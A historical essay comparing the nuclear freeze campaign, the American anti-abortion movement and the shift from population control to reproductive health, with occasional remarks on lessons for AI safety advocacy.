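The bishops ruled out any nuclear attack on population centers, even in retaliation. They saw no situation that would justify using nuclear weapons first, and they were highly skeptical that a nuclear war could stay limited. They accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step toward disarmament. They also called for immediate, bilateral and verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems.

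The last recommendation is very close to the freeze, but the bishops denied endorsing it. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen their own language to avoid being identified with a particular political initiative or having their words used against one. Their halt was also narrower, since it covered only new weapons systems, while Forsberg wanted to stop the production of all warheads and the material for them. They went further on everything else, asking which nuclear threats and uses were moral, while the freeze would have left the American threat to retaliate unchanged.

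Reagan's officials tried to soften the letter. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms* reports that the April 1983 draft replaced "halt" with "curb," and that the bishops restored "halt" at their final meeting. The administration did get two changes, including an acknowledgment of its interest in arms control. The Pope had asked the bishops to separate binding church teaching from its practical application. As a result, Catholics were free, after serious consideration, to reject the passage that mattered most to the freeze campaign. *Catholic Bishops Plunge into Politics*, on conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, uses this distinction to call the letter political, not religious.

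The bishops may not have changed many votes. They released their second draft shortly before the November 1982 elections, and Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* says that eight of nine states "followed their advice." But 74% of Americans had already supported a verifiable bilateral freeze that April. A psychologist and former priest also told Time, "You can't deliver a Catholic vote on anything any more."

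The bishops gave the campaign respectability, along with parishes and schools in which to discuss the subject. They also worried the White House a great deal. Reagan had won the Catholic vote by a single point in 1980, and an anonymous memo from December 1982 proposed using his opposition to abortion to divide the bishops and stop further losses. Among Protestants, the evangelist Billy Graham spoke for the freeze and Jerry Falwell campaigned against it, although a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favored it by more than three to one.

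### How the politicians absorbed the freeze

Absorption, the takeover of a movement's demand by a party or institution, began with the word "freeze." In 1982 a White House aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the "freeze language." Reagan had already endorsed a rival Senate resolution that called for a freeze after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels, so a senator could support "a freeze" and new missiles at the same time.

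Hatfield and the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy had introduced the campaign's preferred resolution on March 10, 1982. The resolution, given in full in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, asked the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze. It set no date and would not have bound the president. In August the House rejected a similar resolution by 204 to 202. Supporters claimed the issue gained them 20 to 30 seats in the November elections, but the country was in a deep recession, which would have hurt Reagan's party anyway.

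The new House passed a freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. By then opponents had attached so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period. Others directed negotiators to protect a vigorous weapons research program and to include air defenses, which Forsberg had left out. About a week later Congress authorized money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have stopped. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

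The Democrats put the freeze into their 1984 platform, again in a diluted form. Under it, a Democratic president would begin with temporary moratoria on some tests and deployments, and these "should lead promptly" to negotiations on a full freeze. The endorsement also served as a party cue, signaling to voters of both parties that the freeze was a Democratic cause. Many activists had preferred Jesse Jackson, but the party nominated Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze without making arms control a defining issue and lost 49 states to Reagan.

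Other events were also hurting the campaign by then. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles, which let him promise an end to the nuclear threat without any agreement to stop building weapons. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to argue for trusting Moscow. Press coverage of the freeze fell quickly after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, and the combined group, now called Peace Action, took up a wider range of issues.

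### Meyer on why movements rise and decline

In explaining the freeze, Meyer gives more weight to what was happening among experts and politicians than to the campaign's wording. Specialists who lose an argument about weapons normally stay inside the system because they expect a hearing next time. When they stop expecting one, they take the argument to the public, out of desperation more than faith in democracy. Movements therefore grow when experts disagree openly and one side feels shut out. People who admire the freeze often credit its wording instead. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), for example, calls the concept powerful because it was so simple and clear.

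This fits the early 1980s well. SALT II, which many arms control experts had supported, failed in the Senate, and officials began to talk about surviving and winning a nuclear war. Forsberg's *Call* had attracted little attention when it first came out. The wording still mattered, because frightened people could also have supported the older moratorium proposal, which never attracted a comparable coalition.

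Meyer explains the decline in a similar way. Marching seems less urgent once a government appears to be dealing with the problem, even if it has not solved it or granted the demand. By 1984 Reagan had opened talks on strategic weapons and softened his language, Congress had debated the freeze at length, and a major party had adopted it. People still supported a freeze in 1983 polls, so a collapse in support is unlikely to explain the movement's decline.

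The theory is hard to test, because experts always disagree about something and historians can decide afterward which disagreement mattered. The timing also fits a little awkwardly, since the strategic arms talks opened in June 1982, the same month as the New York rally, and the campaign stayed strong for another year. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that the talks, officially called START, should be called "STALL," so perhaps people needed time to find them credible.

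If Meyer is right, AI safety had good conditions for organizing in 2026 because company heads and government officials were disagreeing in public. A fairly weak federal testing program could end those conditions if it looked like a solution.

### Did the freeze change Reagan's mind?

Wittner thinks the campaign largely succeeded. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, but on April 17, 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defense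 program.

There are several other explanations:

- European allies wanted talks. According to the History News Network, Reagan committed himself to arms negotiations in May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. The freeze had barely become a national campaign by then. Schmidt was responding partly to protests in his own country, so this was pressure from an antinuclear movement, but a different one.
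- Reagan may have hated nuclear weapons all along, as several recent historians argue. Maar objects that they ignore domestic politics and that Reagan left most nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control.
- The American military buildup may have forced the Soviets to give in. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying that if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers," the Cold War would still be going on. This might explain Soviet concessions, but it does not explain why Reagan changed his language in 1982.
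- Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted agreements. He later said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations, among others, and he met leaders of the freeze campaign. He was also courting Western opinion and had reason to be generous about it.

Meyer points out that officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, which makes their memoirs a poor guide to the campaign's effect. The White House memos are better evidence, and they show that the administration took the freeze very seriously and planned its public statements around it. The campaign therefore almost certainly changed what Reagan said, and probably made him more eager to be seen negotiating. Its effect on the treaties is less clear, because they came after the campaign had faded and depended heavily on Gorbachev. Wittner also overstates the change in saying that the two countries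 had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, since the US Navy was still deploying a new submarine missile.

### What the allies had not agreed on

Nobody wrote an authoritative, detailed version of the freeze. It was unclear how a treaty would handle aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, or how much repair of old missiles would count as building new ones. Supporters also wanted the freeze for different reasons. Many peace activists saw it as the first step toward abolition. Some arms control experts doubted that anyone could negotiate it quickly but endorsed it to push Reagan back into talks. Other arms control experts opposed it because they thought it would distract from SALT II.

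None of this mattered much while the campaign was collecting signatures, but it mattered a great deal once Congress had to vote on particular weapons. At their conference in December 1983, the campaign's leaders decided to ask Congress for a law cutting off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviets stopped too. Members who had voted for both the freeze and the MX could not support this, and the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell.

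The leaders were probably right to start with the short version, because a longer one would have lost them endorsements they needed. Their mistake was waiting until the end of 1983 to say which votes counted as support. If they had announced before the House vote that nobody could back both the freeze and the MX, they would have won fewer than 278 votes, but members would have found it harder to pass off MX funding as consistent with a freeze. The 2025 statement against developing superintelligence is about as short as Forsberg's demand, and its organizers face the same choice about when to say which bills signers should support.

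## Crossing a religious boundary: the American anti-abortion movement

The Catholic bishops who wrote about nuclear war in 1983 had been campaigning against abortion since the 1960s. At first most of their allies were Catholic too, and opponents dismissed the cause as church doctrine. The movement, which calls itself pro-life, tried hard to stop being seen as Catholic and to recruit Protestants. It eventually gained millions of evangelicals (conservative Protestants who stress the Bible and personal conversion). Most of them joined for reasons the founders had not offered, and the movement's politics changed as they joined.

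### New Deal Catholics

When a few doctors began asking for looser abortion laws in the 1930s, their Catholic opponents often sounded like New Deal Democrats, and many of them were. *The Partisan Trajectory of the American Pro-Life Movement* (Williams, 2015) describes how they saw a living wage, the right to join a union and the protection of the fetus as parts of one teaching about human dignity. In 1947 the bishops' political arm sent the United Nations a draft declaration of human rights that included all three, with a right to life from conception at the top. The UN omitted the right to life from conception, but its 1959 declaration on children's rights promised legal protection "before as well as after birth," and Catholic campaigners were still citing it in 1968.

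Catholic bishops organized nationally once state legislatures took up bills to allow abortion in cases such as rape or danger to the woman's health. In 1967 they chose James McHugh, a priest who ran their Family Life Bureau, to lead the effort, according to Karrer's *The National Right to Life Committee* (2011). The bishops provided $50,000, and the National Right to Life Committee started work the next year. By mid-1972 it had about 250 state and local affiliates.

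Opponents could easily present the movement as an attempt to impose one church's beliefs on everybody. The Catholic League's *The Anti-Catholic Roots of Roe v. Wade* quotes a New York legislator who objected to a request to "enact into law church doctrine." The League, a Catholic advocacy group, attributes this charge to a planned effort by the abortion-rights organization NARAL. There may have been such an effort, but the charge was easy to make without one because the bishops had founded the main anti-abortion organization. McHugh himself said in 1973 that the country had a pro-life movement only because of Catholics and their church. The bishops' earlier campaign against contraception made the charge more credible, since most Protestants had come to accept birth control. Thirteen states loosened their abortion laws between 1967 and 1970, and four then repealed almost all restrictions.

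### Separating from the bishops

*The Pro-Life Movement* (Williams, 2022) explains that McHugh began by keeping contraception out of the abortion campaign. Activists also used arguments that did not depend on church teaching. Lawyers claimed that the Fourteenth Amendment, the basis of the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools, protected the fetus. Doctors pointed to embryology, and local groups showed voters photographs of fetuses, which most Americans had never seen before the mid-1960s. Some Black Democrats argued that officials would push poor Black women into abortions to save on welfare. In September 1972, several hundred young activists tore up their birth certificates on the Washington Mall and heard a Lutheran minister, Richard John Neuhaus, condemn both abortion and the Vietnam War.

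The leadership changed as well. Before 1973, Protestants led the state organizations in Arizona (an Episcopalian), Minnesota (a Methodist), Michigan (a Presbyterian) and North Dakota (a Lutheran). In January 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion. That May the national committee incorporated separately from the bishops, partly to attract Protestants. The papers of the National Right to Life Committee (1973) describe it as "non-sectarian" and list 15 directors, including six physicians, two lawyers and one minister. One of the physicians, Mildred Jefferson, the first Black woman to graduate from Harvard Medical School, became the committee's president in 1975. A manual for new local groups recommended starting with six or eight people, from different religions where possible. They had to agree only that the right to life needed defending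 and that "easy abortion" threatened human dignity.

These steps changed the movement's spokespeople much faster than its membership. In 1972 New York's organization was still 85% Catholic, even after its president had tried hard to recruit Protestants and Jews. The Protestants who joined mostly came from older, more liberal denominations and shared the Catholic activists' politics.

Williams, whose book *Defenders of the unborn* covers these years, told Camosy (2017) that the campaign won legislative victories before *Roe* because it was a liberal movement. It won dozens after 1970, but Catholics had been using the language of human rights since 1947, including in the years when they lost in state after state. Two things had changed by the early 1970s. New York's hospitals were performing about 200,000 abortions a year under the state's new law, which alarmed many people, and the photographs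 had become common. Surveys suggested that the photographs decided a 1972 referendum in Michigan in the movement's favor. The liberal arguments probably helped keep Democrats such as Senator Edward Kennedy on the movement's side, but they can't explain the turnaround by themselves.

### How the evangelicals came in

Most evangelicals in the late 1960s disliked both sides. In a 1970 poll, 80% of Southern Baptist pastors opposed removing all restrictions on abortion in the first three months. But 71% would have allowed it after rape or incest, and 70% to protect the woman's health. Their denomination, the country's largest Protestant one, changed its position gradually:

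- In 1971 the Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution On Abortion* asked members to work for laws that would allow abortion in cases such as rape, incest, severe fetal deformity and likely damage to the mother's physical, mental or emotional health.
- In 1974, a year after *Roe*, delegates reaffirmed this position in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution On Abortion And Sanctity Of Human Life*, describing it as a middle ground between abortion on demand and the view that all abortion is murder.
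- In 1976 they condemned abortion for "selfish non-therapeutic reasons" but also affirmed that government had a limited role in the matter.
- In 1980 a new *Resolution On Abortion* favored a law or constitutional amendment prohibiting abortion except to save the mother's life.

Distrust of Catholics partly explains the delay. A Baptist newspaper in Virginia welcomed *Roe* as an advance for religious liberty. As late as 1977, Foy Valentine, a senior Southern Baptist official, complained about the bishops' well-financed campaign for their "absolutist position."

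In 1975 the theologian Harold O. J. Brown founded the Christian Action Council with help from Ruth Graham, the wife of the evangelist Billy Graham, and the surgeon C. Everett Koop. Protestants who objected to abortion now had their own organization, but in Williams's view they still lacked a specifically evangelical reason to make the issue a priority.

Francis Schaeffer, a Presbyterian missionary and popular author, gave evangelicals their own argument against abortion. In *How Should We Then Live?* (1976) and *Whatever Happened to the Human Race?* (1979), the second written with the surgeon C. Everett Koop, he repeated many of the Catholic arguments, including the scientific evidence and the warning that infanticide and euthanasia would follow. But New Deal Catholics had wanted the government to protect the weak, while Schaeffer blamed abortion on a secular government whose courts had abandoned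 Christian values. His argument linked abortion to pornography, homosexuality and the sexual revolution, which evangelicals were already fighting. The Baptist pastor Jerry Falwell first preached against abortion in February 1978 and put it at the top of the agenda when he founded the Moral Majority, a conservative lobbying group, the next year. By 1980, according to a Gallup poll, evangelicals were more likely than Catholics to oppose abortion.

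The committee's non-sectarian case made it easier for evangelicals to join, but few did until other evangelicals gave them reasons of their own. This sequence may be relevant to AI safety groups that hope to win over churches.

### Abortion or the schools?

The historian Randall Balmer argues in *The Historian's Pickaxe* that a government threat to the tax exemptions of Christian schools, rather than *Roe*, brought evangelicals into politics. At a conference in 1990, he heard Paul Weyrich, a conservative strategist who had spent years trying to organize evangelicals, say that abortion had nothing to do with it. Weyrich had failed to rally them around abortion, pornography or school prayer, and their leaders responded only when the schools' exemptions were threatened.

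The dispute began with private schools that white parents in Mississippi had set up to avoid desegregation. In 1971 a federal court ruled that racially discriminatory schools could not be tax-exempt, and in January 1976 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked the exemption of Bob Jones University, which had long excluded Black students. In August 1978 the IRS proposed a stricter rule for schools that had opened or expanded when nearby public schools desegregated. To stay tax-exempt, they would have to meet a quota of minority students or show that they operated in good faith without discriminating. The agency received more than 125,000 letters of protest. A year later *Conservative Digest* listed evangelicals' complaints about President Carter, with the IRS rules first and no mention of abortion. Ed Dobson, a former aide to Falwell, could not remember anyone giving abortion as a reason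 to start the Moral Majority.

In *Fact-Checking Randall Balmer's Urban Legend*, Jonathan Whitehead, a lawyer who represents religious clients, disputes the part about segregation. He points out that Weyrich's remarks in the published proceedings mention federal moves against Christian schools but not race. An association of Christian schools told Congress that it objected not to taking exemptions away from segregationist schools but to the presumption that other schools were segregationist too. Whitehead also argues that abortion already mattered in November 1978, when Iowa voters removed Senator Dick Clark over his position on it.

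Whitehead is right that people could oppose the rules without defending segregation. But in another recollection, which Balmer quotes, Weyrich connected the dispute with "so-called de facto segregation." Clark's defeat is weak evidence about evangelicals, since the voters who cared may have been Catholic. Both sides also rely heavily on the memories of organizers, who knew what motivated the pastors they worked with but not necessarily what motivated ordinary churchgoers. A sample of the protest letters would be better evidence of churchgoers' motives.

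Balmer and Williams are partly answering different questions. Balmer asks what brought evangelical leaders into national politics, and Williams asks why evangelicals turned against abortion. The 1978 rules cannot have started the opposition to abortion, because a leading evangelical magazine was urging readers to join right-to-life groups in 1971 and Southern Baptist pastors were lobbying for a stricter resolution by 1976. But Falwell's first national campaign, in 1977, was against gay rights, which doesn't fit the claim that *Roe* immediately brought evangelicals into politics. Williams quotes the 1976 Southern Baptist resolution's statement that every abortion ends an innocent life, while Balmer quotes its line about limited government.

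Concern about abortion probably grew through the 1970s for its own reasons, and the fight over schools probably helped turn people who shared that concern into a political force. The anti-abortion movement thus gained recruits who already had other grievances, and a reputation associated with those grievances. Balmer's account circulated widely again when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, although Catholics had been campaigning against abortion for decades before the schools dispute began.

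### What the new base changed

In 1971 Minnesota's anti-abortion group wanted medical care, financial assistance, homes for unwed mothers and effective welfare programs as alternatives to abortion. In 1973 the national committee's statement of purpose still mentioned society's duty to support mother and child. Richard Viguerie, a conservative strategist, claimed in 1982 that liberalism's offenses began "with high taxes" and ended with abortion, a view that Catholics in 1947 would have found hard to understand. By the end of the century, the national committee had dropped most of its concern with poverty.

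The movement's antipoverty wing was already in trouble before most evangelicals arrived. After *Roe*, every major group's first priority was a Human Life Amendment, which would protect life from conception. The groups refused to support any politician who did not endorse it, even one whose policies might have reduced the number of abortions. Eunice Kennedy Shriver, a popular speaker at the movement's events, considered the amendment unrealistic and wanted to work on prenatal care and childcare instead. She left the movement in the mid-1970s. Meanwhile, feminists were persuading Democrats that abortion was a matter of women's equality, and Shriver's brother Edward Kennedy had come to support abortion rights by 1975. The 1976 platforms made the difference between the parties clear to voters, with the Republicans backing an amendment and the Democrats cautiously supporting *Roe*.

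So the evangelicals mostly filled a gap that departing liberals had left. Most evangelicals distrusted federal poverty programs and supported the death penalty and Reagan's arms buildup, which made it much harder for the liberals to come back. George Higgins, a priest who had worked for the bishops for decades, warned in 1980 that Catholics who collaborated with the right on abortion "risk defeat of the overall social justice agenda." In 1983 the bishops began to promote a "consistent ethic of life" that also opposed nuclear war and capital punishment. This position gave Catholics a reason to disagree with both parties, and most activists did not take it up. Some of the old liberals changed their politics. Neuhaus, who had denounced the Vietnam War in 1972, later founded a conservative magazine and defended the Iraq War.

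Depending on one party also excluded potential supporters. In 2022 Williams estimated that about 30% of Democrats held pro-life views, but the national committee was directing its support in congressional races to Republicans.

The new allies did not agree on tactics either. After Republicans won the Senate in 1980, Senator Orrin Hatch proposed a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress and the states restrict abortion. The bishops supported it, while stricter activists, including the American Life League, wanted an outright ban. The version that reached a vote in June 1983 stated only that the Constitution did not secure a right to abortion. It got 49 votes, far short of the two-thirds it needed.

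Direct action caused another split. Catholic veterans of the antiwar movement brought sit-ins to abortion clinics in the 1970s. In the late 1980s Operation Rescue, led by the evangelical Randall Terry, turned them into mass blockades that led to tens of thousands of arrests. The national committee stuck to lobbying and elections. In 1994, after extremists had begun killing abortion providers, Congress made blocking a clinic a federal crime.

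The Southern Baptists joined the movement late but eventually went further than many of the people already in it. In 2021 they called for an immediate ban on abortion without exception, fifty years after asking for laws that would allow it in several situations (Loller and Smith, 2021, *Southern Baptists vote to probe leaders' sex abuse response*). They disagreed about what this meant in practice. ChurchLeaders' *SBC Apologizes to Sexual Abuse Survivors, Reaffirms Pro-Life Beliefs* reports that the committee drafting the next year's resolutions left out language on criminalization because, its chairman said, none of its members believed in it.

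### From *Roe* to Dobbs

After the amendment failed, the movement concentrated on changing the Supreme Court. This goal was more modest, because overturning *Roe* would only let each state decide whether to ban abortion. In the meantime, activists pursued restrictions that more people supported, especially on late abortions. By 2020, about a third of the states banned abortion after 20 weeks.

The strategy took a long time and nearly failed. In 1992 the Court reaffirmed the core of *Roe* by five votes to four, although Reagan and George H. W. Bush had appointed five of the justices. Donald Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to appoint judges who would overturn *Roe*, won about four in five white evangelical voters, and filled three seats in a single term. All three appointees joined the five-justice majority that overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June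 2022. Evangelical votes clearly helped, but so did the timing of the vacancies, which no movement controls.

When states put abortion itself on the ballot, the movement has usually lost. Voters in more than ten states have passed abortion-rights measures since *Dobbs*, including Republican-leaning Ohio and Montana. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) describes the four votes of November 2026:

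- Missouri voters rejected a ban on most abortions, which would have replaced a law protecting abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb. The proposal also prohibited gender transition treatment for minors, so the result does not measure opinion on abortion alone.
- Virginia added a right to reproductive freedom to its constitution.
- Nevada approved a right to abortion until viability for the second time, as its constitution requires.
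- Idaho, which bans nearly all abortions, voted to keep its ban.

The Mormon church opposed the abortion-rights measures in Idaho and Nevada and gave $1 million to the campaign against the Idaho measure. Its side won only in Idaho, which is so conservative that the state's abortion ban might have survived without the church's help.

Americans could elect the politicians who made *Dobbs* possible and still vote for abortion rights, because candidates also have positions on taxes, immigration and everything else. Many people who voted for Trump did not want a ban. But abortion could decide the votes of the movement's core supporters, so Republican candidates had good reason to promise them judges. The movement also needed only five justices to overturn *Roe*, whereas a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A ballot measure removes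 most of these advantages, because every voter decides on a single subject. Even so, an abortion-rights amendment failed in Florida in 2024 with 57% of the vote, because the state requires 60%.

The movement has therefore achieved its legal aim but not most of its wider program. Many states have banned abortion, but the national number of abortions has risen slightly since *Dobbs*, largely because of abortion pills. The movement has also weakened politically. Kristan Hawkins of Students for Life and Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council blamed Republican timidity for the losses in 2026, but neither has another major party to turn to. The share of voters who called abortion very important fell from 56% before the 2022 midterms to 46% in October 2026.

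AI safety has nearly the opposite problem, because safety rules have broad support but few voters treat AI as a priority. A fairly small group of people who reliably voted based on candidates' positions on AI might influence Congress more than a rise of ten percentage points in general support.

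## Changing the stated goal: from population control to reproductive health

Evangelicals changed the anti-abortion movement's politics but kept its goal, whereas the movement against population growth changed its goal. From the 1950s its leaders tried to lower birth rates in poor countries. In 1994 many of the same organizations, along with women's health groups and most of the world's governments, agreed to aim for reproductive health instead. People would decide for themselves how many children to have, and programs would provide the care they needed to carry out that decision safely.

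### Demographers, donors and eugenicists

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's supposed hereditary quality by getting "fit" people to have more children and stopping the "unfit" from having any. In *Controlling Passions*, the historian Matthew Connelly traces the population movement partly to a 1930s alliance between eugenicists and feminists who wanted women to control their own fertility. They called their common cause "family planning," a term that, he points out, didn't specify who would do the planning.

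Demographers supplied the theory behind population control. Until the late 1940s, according to The New York Review of Books, most of them expected birth rates to fall without much help as countries grew richer. Around 1950 they began to argue that falling death rates had made populations grow so fast that poor countries might never get richer. If they were right, contraception had to come before economic growth. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952 to work on the problem, and the Ford Foundation paid for programs in India. American officials worried that hungry countries would turn communist.

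The funders knew they were poorly placed to promote population control themselves. Gyan Prakash, in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, describes how Ford's chief in Delhi won over India's skeptical health minister in 1955. Rockefeller paid personally for two American experts to advise her, so that they would not seem to represent his family's foundation or Ford. When the United Nations (UN) set up a population fund, a senior official wanted a director who was "Catholic and brown." The job went to Rafael Salas of the Philippines, but neither his appointment nor Rockefeller's personal payment changed what the programs did.

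In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. A year later Congress gave the US Agency for International Development (USAID) $50 million for family planning, twenty times as much as three years before. The economist Stephen Enke had calculated that paying poor people to accept sterilization or an intrauterine device (IUD) did 250 times as much for economic development as other aid. One of his studies helped persuade President Johnson to withhold food aid from India despite the threat of famine. Robert McNamara, who ran the World Bank, was reluctant to pay for health care because it usually lowered the death rate. Effective altruists also rank causes by estimated return, though they have far less power than a government over the people they want to help.

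Governments and donors turned these aims into demographic targets, which set a level of births, population growth or contraceptive use to reach by a certain date. Managers then gave field workers quotas of "acceptors." By 1977 seven countries were paying staff according to how many IUDs they inserted.

### Sterilization in Alabama and India

In the United States, doctors acting under state eugenics laws had sterilized more than 60,000 people by the 1970s, many of them in institutions. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with an X, thinking it was for contraceptive injections. The next year a federal judge found that an unknown number of poor people had agreed to be sterilized under threat of losing their welfare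 benefits.

India went much further. In 1966 its government adopted a policy, recommended by the Population Council, Ford and others, that paid the states 30 rupees for every vasectomy and 11 for every IUD, to divide among patients, staff and recruiters. In Bihar, during a famine, the number of people coming forward doubled within a year to 200,000. Prakash concludes that the program was coercive well before the Emergency, because starving people could hardly refuse the money.

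The quotas also worked badly as population control. In Uttar Pradesh, officials falsified the ages of men having vasectomies, and almost half of the men were over 50. In Maharashtra, 43% of women who got an IUD reported severe bleeding. Indian women began refusing the device, and it took nearly 20 years to become popular again.

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed more than 100,000 opponents. Her son Sanjay took charge of population control. Officials made sterilization a condition for getting land, irrigation water, electricity, rickshaw licenses and medical care. Police fired on crowds to keep some sterilization camps open. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) points out that the pressure varied a great deal between districts. The government carried out more than eight million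 sterilizations in twelve months, over three times as many as in the previous year. By its own count, 1,774 people died from botched operations.

Foreign donors knew that men were being forcibly sterilized. A Swedish official admitted that stories of men being "dragged to the sterilization premises" were true in far too many cases, and recommended "civilized and gentle pressure" instead. Sweden, the World Bank and the International Planned Parenthood Federation decided to increase their funding.

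Gandhi's Congress Party was voted out in 1977, losing 141 of 142 seats in the states where sterilizations had risen most. That figure overstates the effect of sterilization, because many of those voters had also lived through mass arrests and slum clearance. It's easy to see why the stigma lasted. People objected to what programs had done to people's bodies, and a new director or a friendlier slogan could not address that.

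### The case for voluntary family planning

Most family planning programs did not coerce anyone, and many people who worked in the field resented Connelly's history. One told the reviewer for The New York Review of Books that such books only added "fuel to the furnace" for religious conservatives opposed to family planning. The reviewer agreed that Connelly says too little about the benefits of family planning, but blamed the abuses, rather than the people who reported them, for fueling that opposition.

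In the best defense, *Getting family planning and population back on track* (2014), Malcolm Potts argues that no woman can choose a small family until she can separate sex from childbearing. When contraception was illegal in the United States, the average number of children per woman took 58 years to fall from 6 to 3.5. In Thailand, where modern methods were available, a similar fall took eight years. Thailand also had twentieth-century schools, incomes and child survival, so contraception doesn't explain all of the difference in speed.

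Connelly says that family planning programs explain at most about a quarter of the worldwide fall in birth rates since the 1950s. He cites Brazil, where the rate plunged although the government made little effort to lower it. Potts also cites Brazil, but credits access to contraception for the fall. Both can be right, because Brazilian women got much of their contraception from pharmacies and private doctors. If so, there was real demand for contraception, and it could be met without quotas.

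Reimert Ravenholt, who ran USAID's population program, insisted at the time that incentives were unnecessary and that supplying contraception to women who already wanted it was enough, or at least worth trying first. But his agency offered hospitals in Indonesia, Pakistan and the Philippines a fee for each sterilization.

### Bucharest and Rockefeller's change of mind

In May 1973 two dozen population experts met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss aid for family planning. All were men, and only two came from the global South, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Some expected the UN's population conference in Bucharest in August 1974 to produce a worldwide commitment to slow population growth.

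Delegates in Bucharest proposed more than 300 amendments to the draft plan and rejected an American proposal to reduce average family size. Newly independent countries suspected that rich countries wanted to interfere in their affairs, and feminists objected that the draft hardly mentioned women. The final plan treated population as one part of economic and social development.

Karan Singh, India's health minister, gave the conference its most famous line, "development is the best contraceptive." Less than two years later, he announced that simply waiting for education and development to lower the birth rate was "not a practical solution." He said Indian states could make sterilization compulsory, and he went on to oversee the worst of the population control programs.

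Rockefeller's views changed more fundamentally. In 1973 he had hired Joan Dunlop, a women's health advocate, for a fresh view. She told him that a handful of men controlled both the funding and the thinking, and had stopped producing new ideas. Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, drafted a speech for Rockefeller to give in Bucharest, and Dunlop criticized it line by line. She and Adrienne Germain then wrote the version he delivered, which called for a "deep and probing reappraisal" and for "new and urgent attention to the role of women."

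Rockefeller also changed the people in charge. Berelson resigned soon afterward, officially because of his health, and later wrote that things had changed "in your view for the better, in my view for the worse." In 1976 Rockefeller and Dunlop replaced him with George Zeidenstein, a self-described feminist from Ford's office in Bangladesh, against the advice of most of the old guard. Dunlop could make this change quickly because Rockefeller, one of those few powerful men, supported her. AI safety also depends heavily on one funder, which could change the field's direction just as quickly, for better or worse.

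Other donors moved more slowly, as their support for India's Emergency showed.

### The bargain at Cairo

Population control became harder to defend as a goal in the 1980s. After the UN's population fund and the International Planned Parenthood Federation had helped China with its one-child policy, which in some cases led to forced abortions, President Reagan cut off their US funding. Meanwhile, women were gaining power inside the movement. Nafis Sadik took over the UN fund in 1987 and broadened its work. Dunlop and Germain went on to lead the International Women's Health Coalition, which joined feminist networks from the global South in lobbying governments.

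Senderowicz and Nandagiri (2025), in *Thirty years of 'strange bedmates'*, explain the agreement that these groups and the population organizations reached at the Cairo conference of September 1994. The population side gave up coercion. The feminists accepted that governments could still want lower birth rates, as long as all contraceptive use was voluntary. Some feminists thought this was a mistake, and warned that population programs would simply borrow their language. At the conference, 179 states adopted a program of action that differed from the old approach in most practical respects:

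| | Population control | Reproductive health |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fewer births, mainly to speed up economic growth | People decide on the number, spacing and timing of their children |
| What managers count | Births averted, IUDs inserted, operations performed | Unmet need for services, and their quality as users see it |
| Services | Mostly contraception and sterilization | Also care in pregnancy and childbirth, and treatment for infertility, sexually transmitted diseases and reproductive cancers |
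| Payments | Cash for patients, bounties for recruiters | Mostly education and voluntary measures |
| Who runs programs | Officials, doctors and demographers | Women take part in planning, management and evaluation |

In the program published by the United Nations, the delegates declared that coercion "has no part to play" and that governments should not impose client-recruitment quotas on family planning workers. But they called demographic goals a legitimate part of a government's development strategy, and only encouraged governments to rely mostly on education and voluntary measures instead of incentives. Connelly's summary, that the states rejected targets and incentives, therefore slightly overstates what they agreed to.

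### Quotas after 1994

To tell whether a family planning program has changed its practices or only its stated goal, it helps to look at what supervisors count when they evaluate field workers and what happens to women who refuse contraception.

India failed the first part of this test for much of the period. The central government dropped its national targets for contraceptive methods in 1996, but local officials kept setting them. The World (2010) reported that critics were again complaining of targets "from above", and Human Rights Watch (2012) found states offering cars, gold coins and prize drawings to promote sterilization. In 2014 more than a dozen women died after sterilization operations at a camp in an abandoned hospital in Chhattisgarh. Two years later the Supreme Court told the government to end such camps.

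The backlash from voters against the Emergency made politicians afraid of sterilizing men, so they continued sterilization but turned to women. The government sterilized 6.2 million men in 1976, but women now have 93% of the operations, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Other governments ignored the agreement more openly. China kept its one-child policy until the end of 2015. Peru's government sterilized about 270,000 women between 1996 and 2000, most of them poor and indigenous, and many without proper consent. Its president, Alberto Fujimori, had defended family planning as a matter of women's rights at the UN women's conference in 1995.

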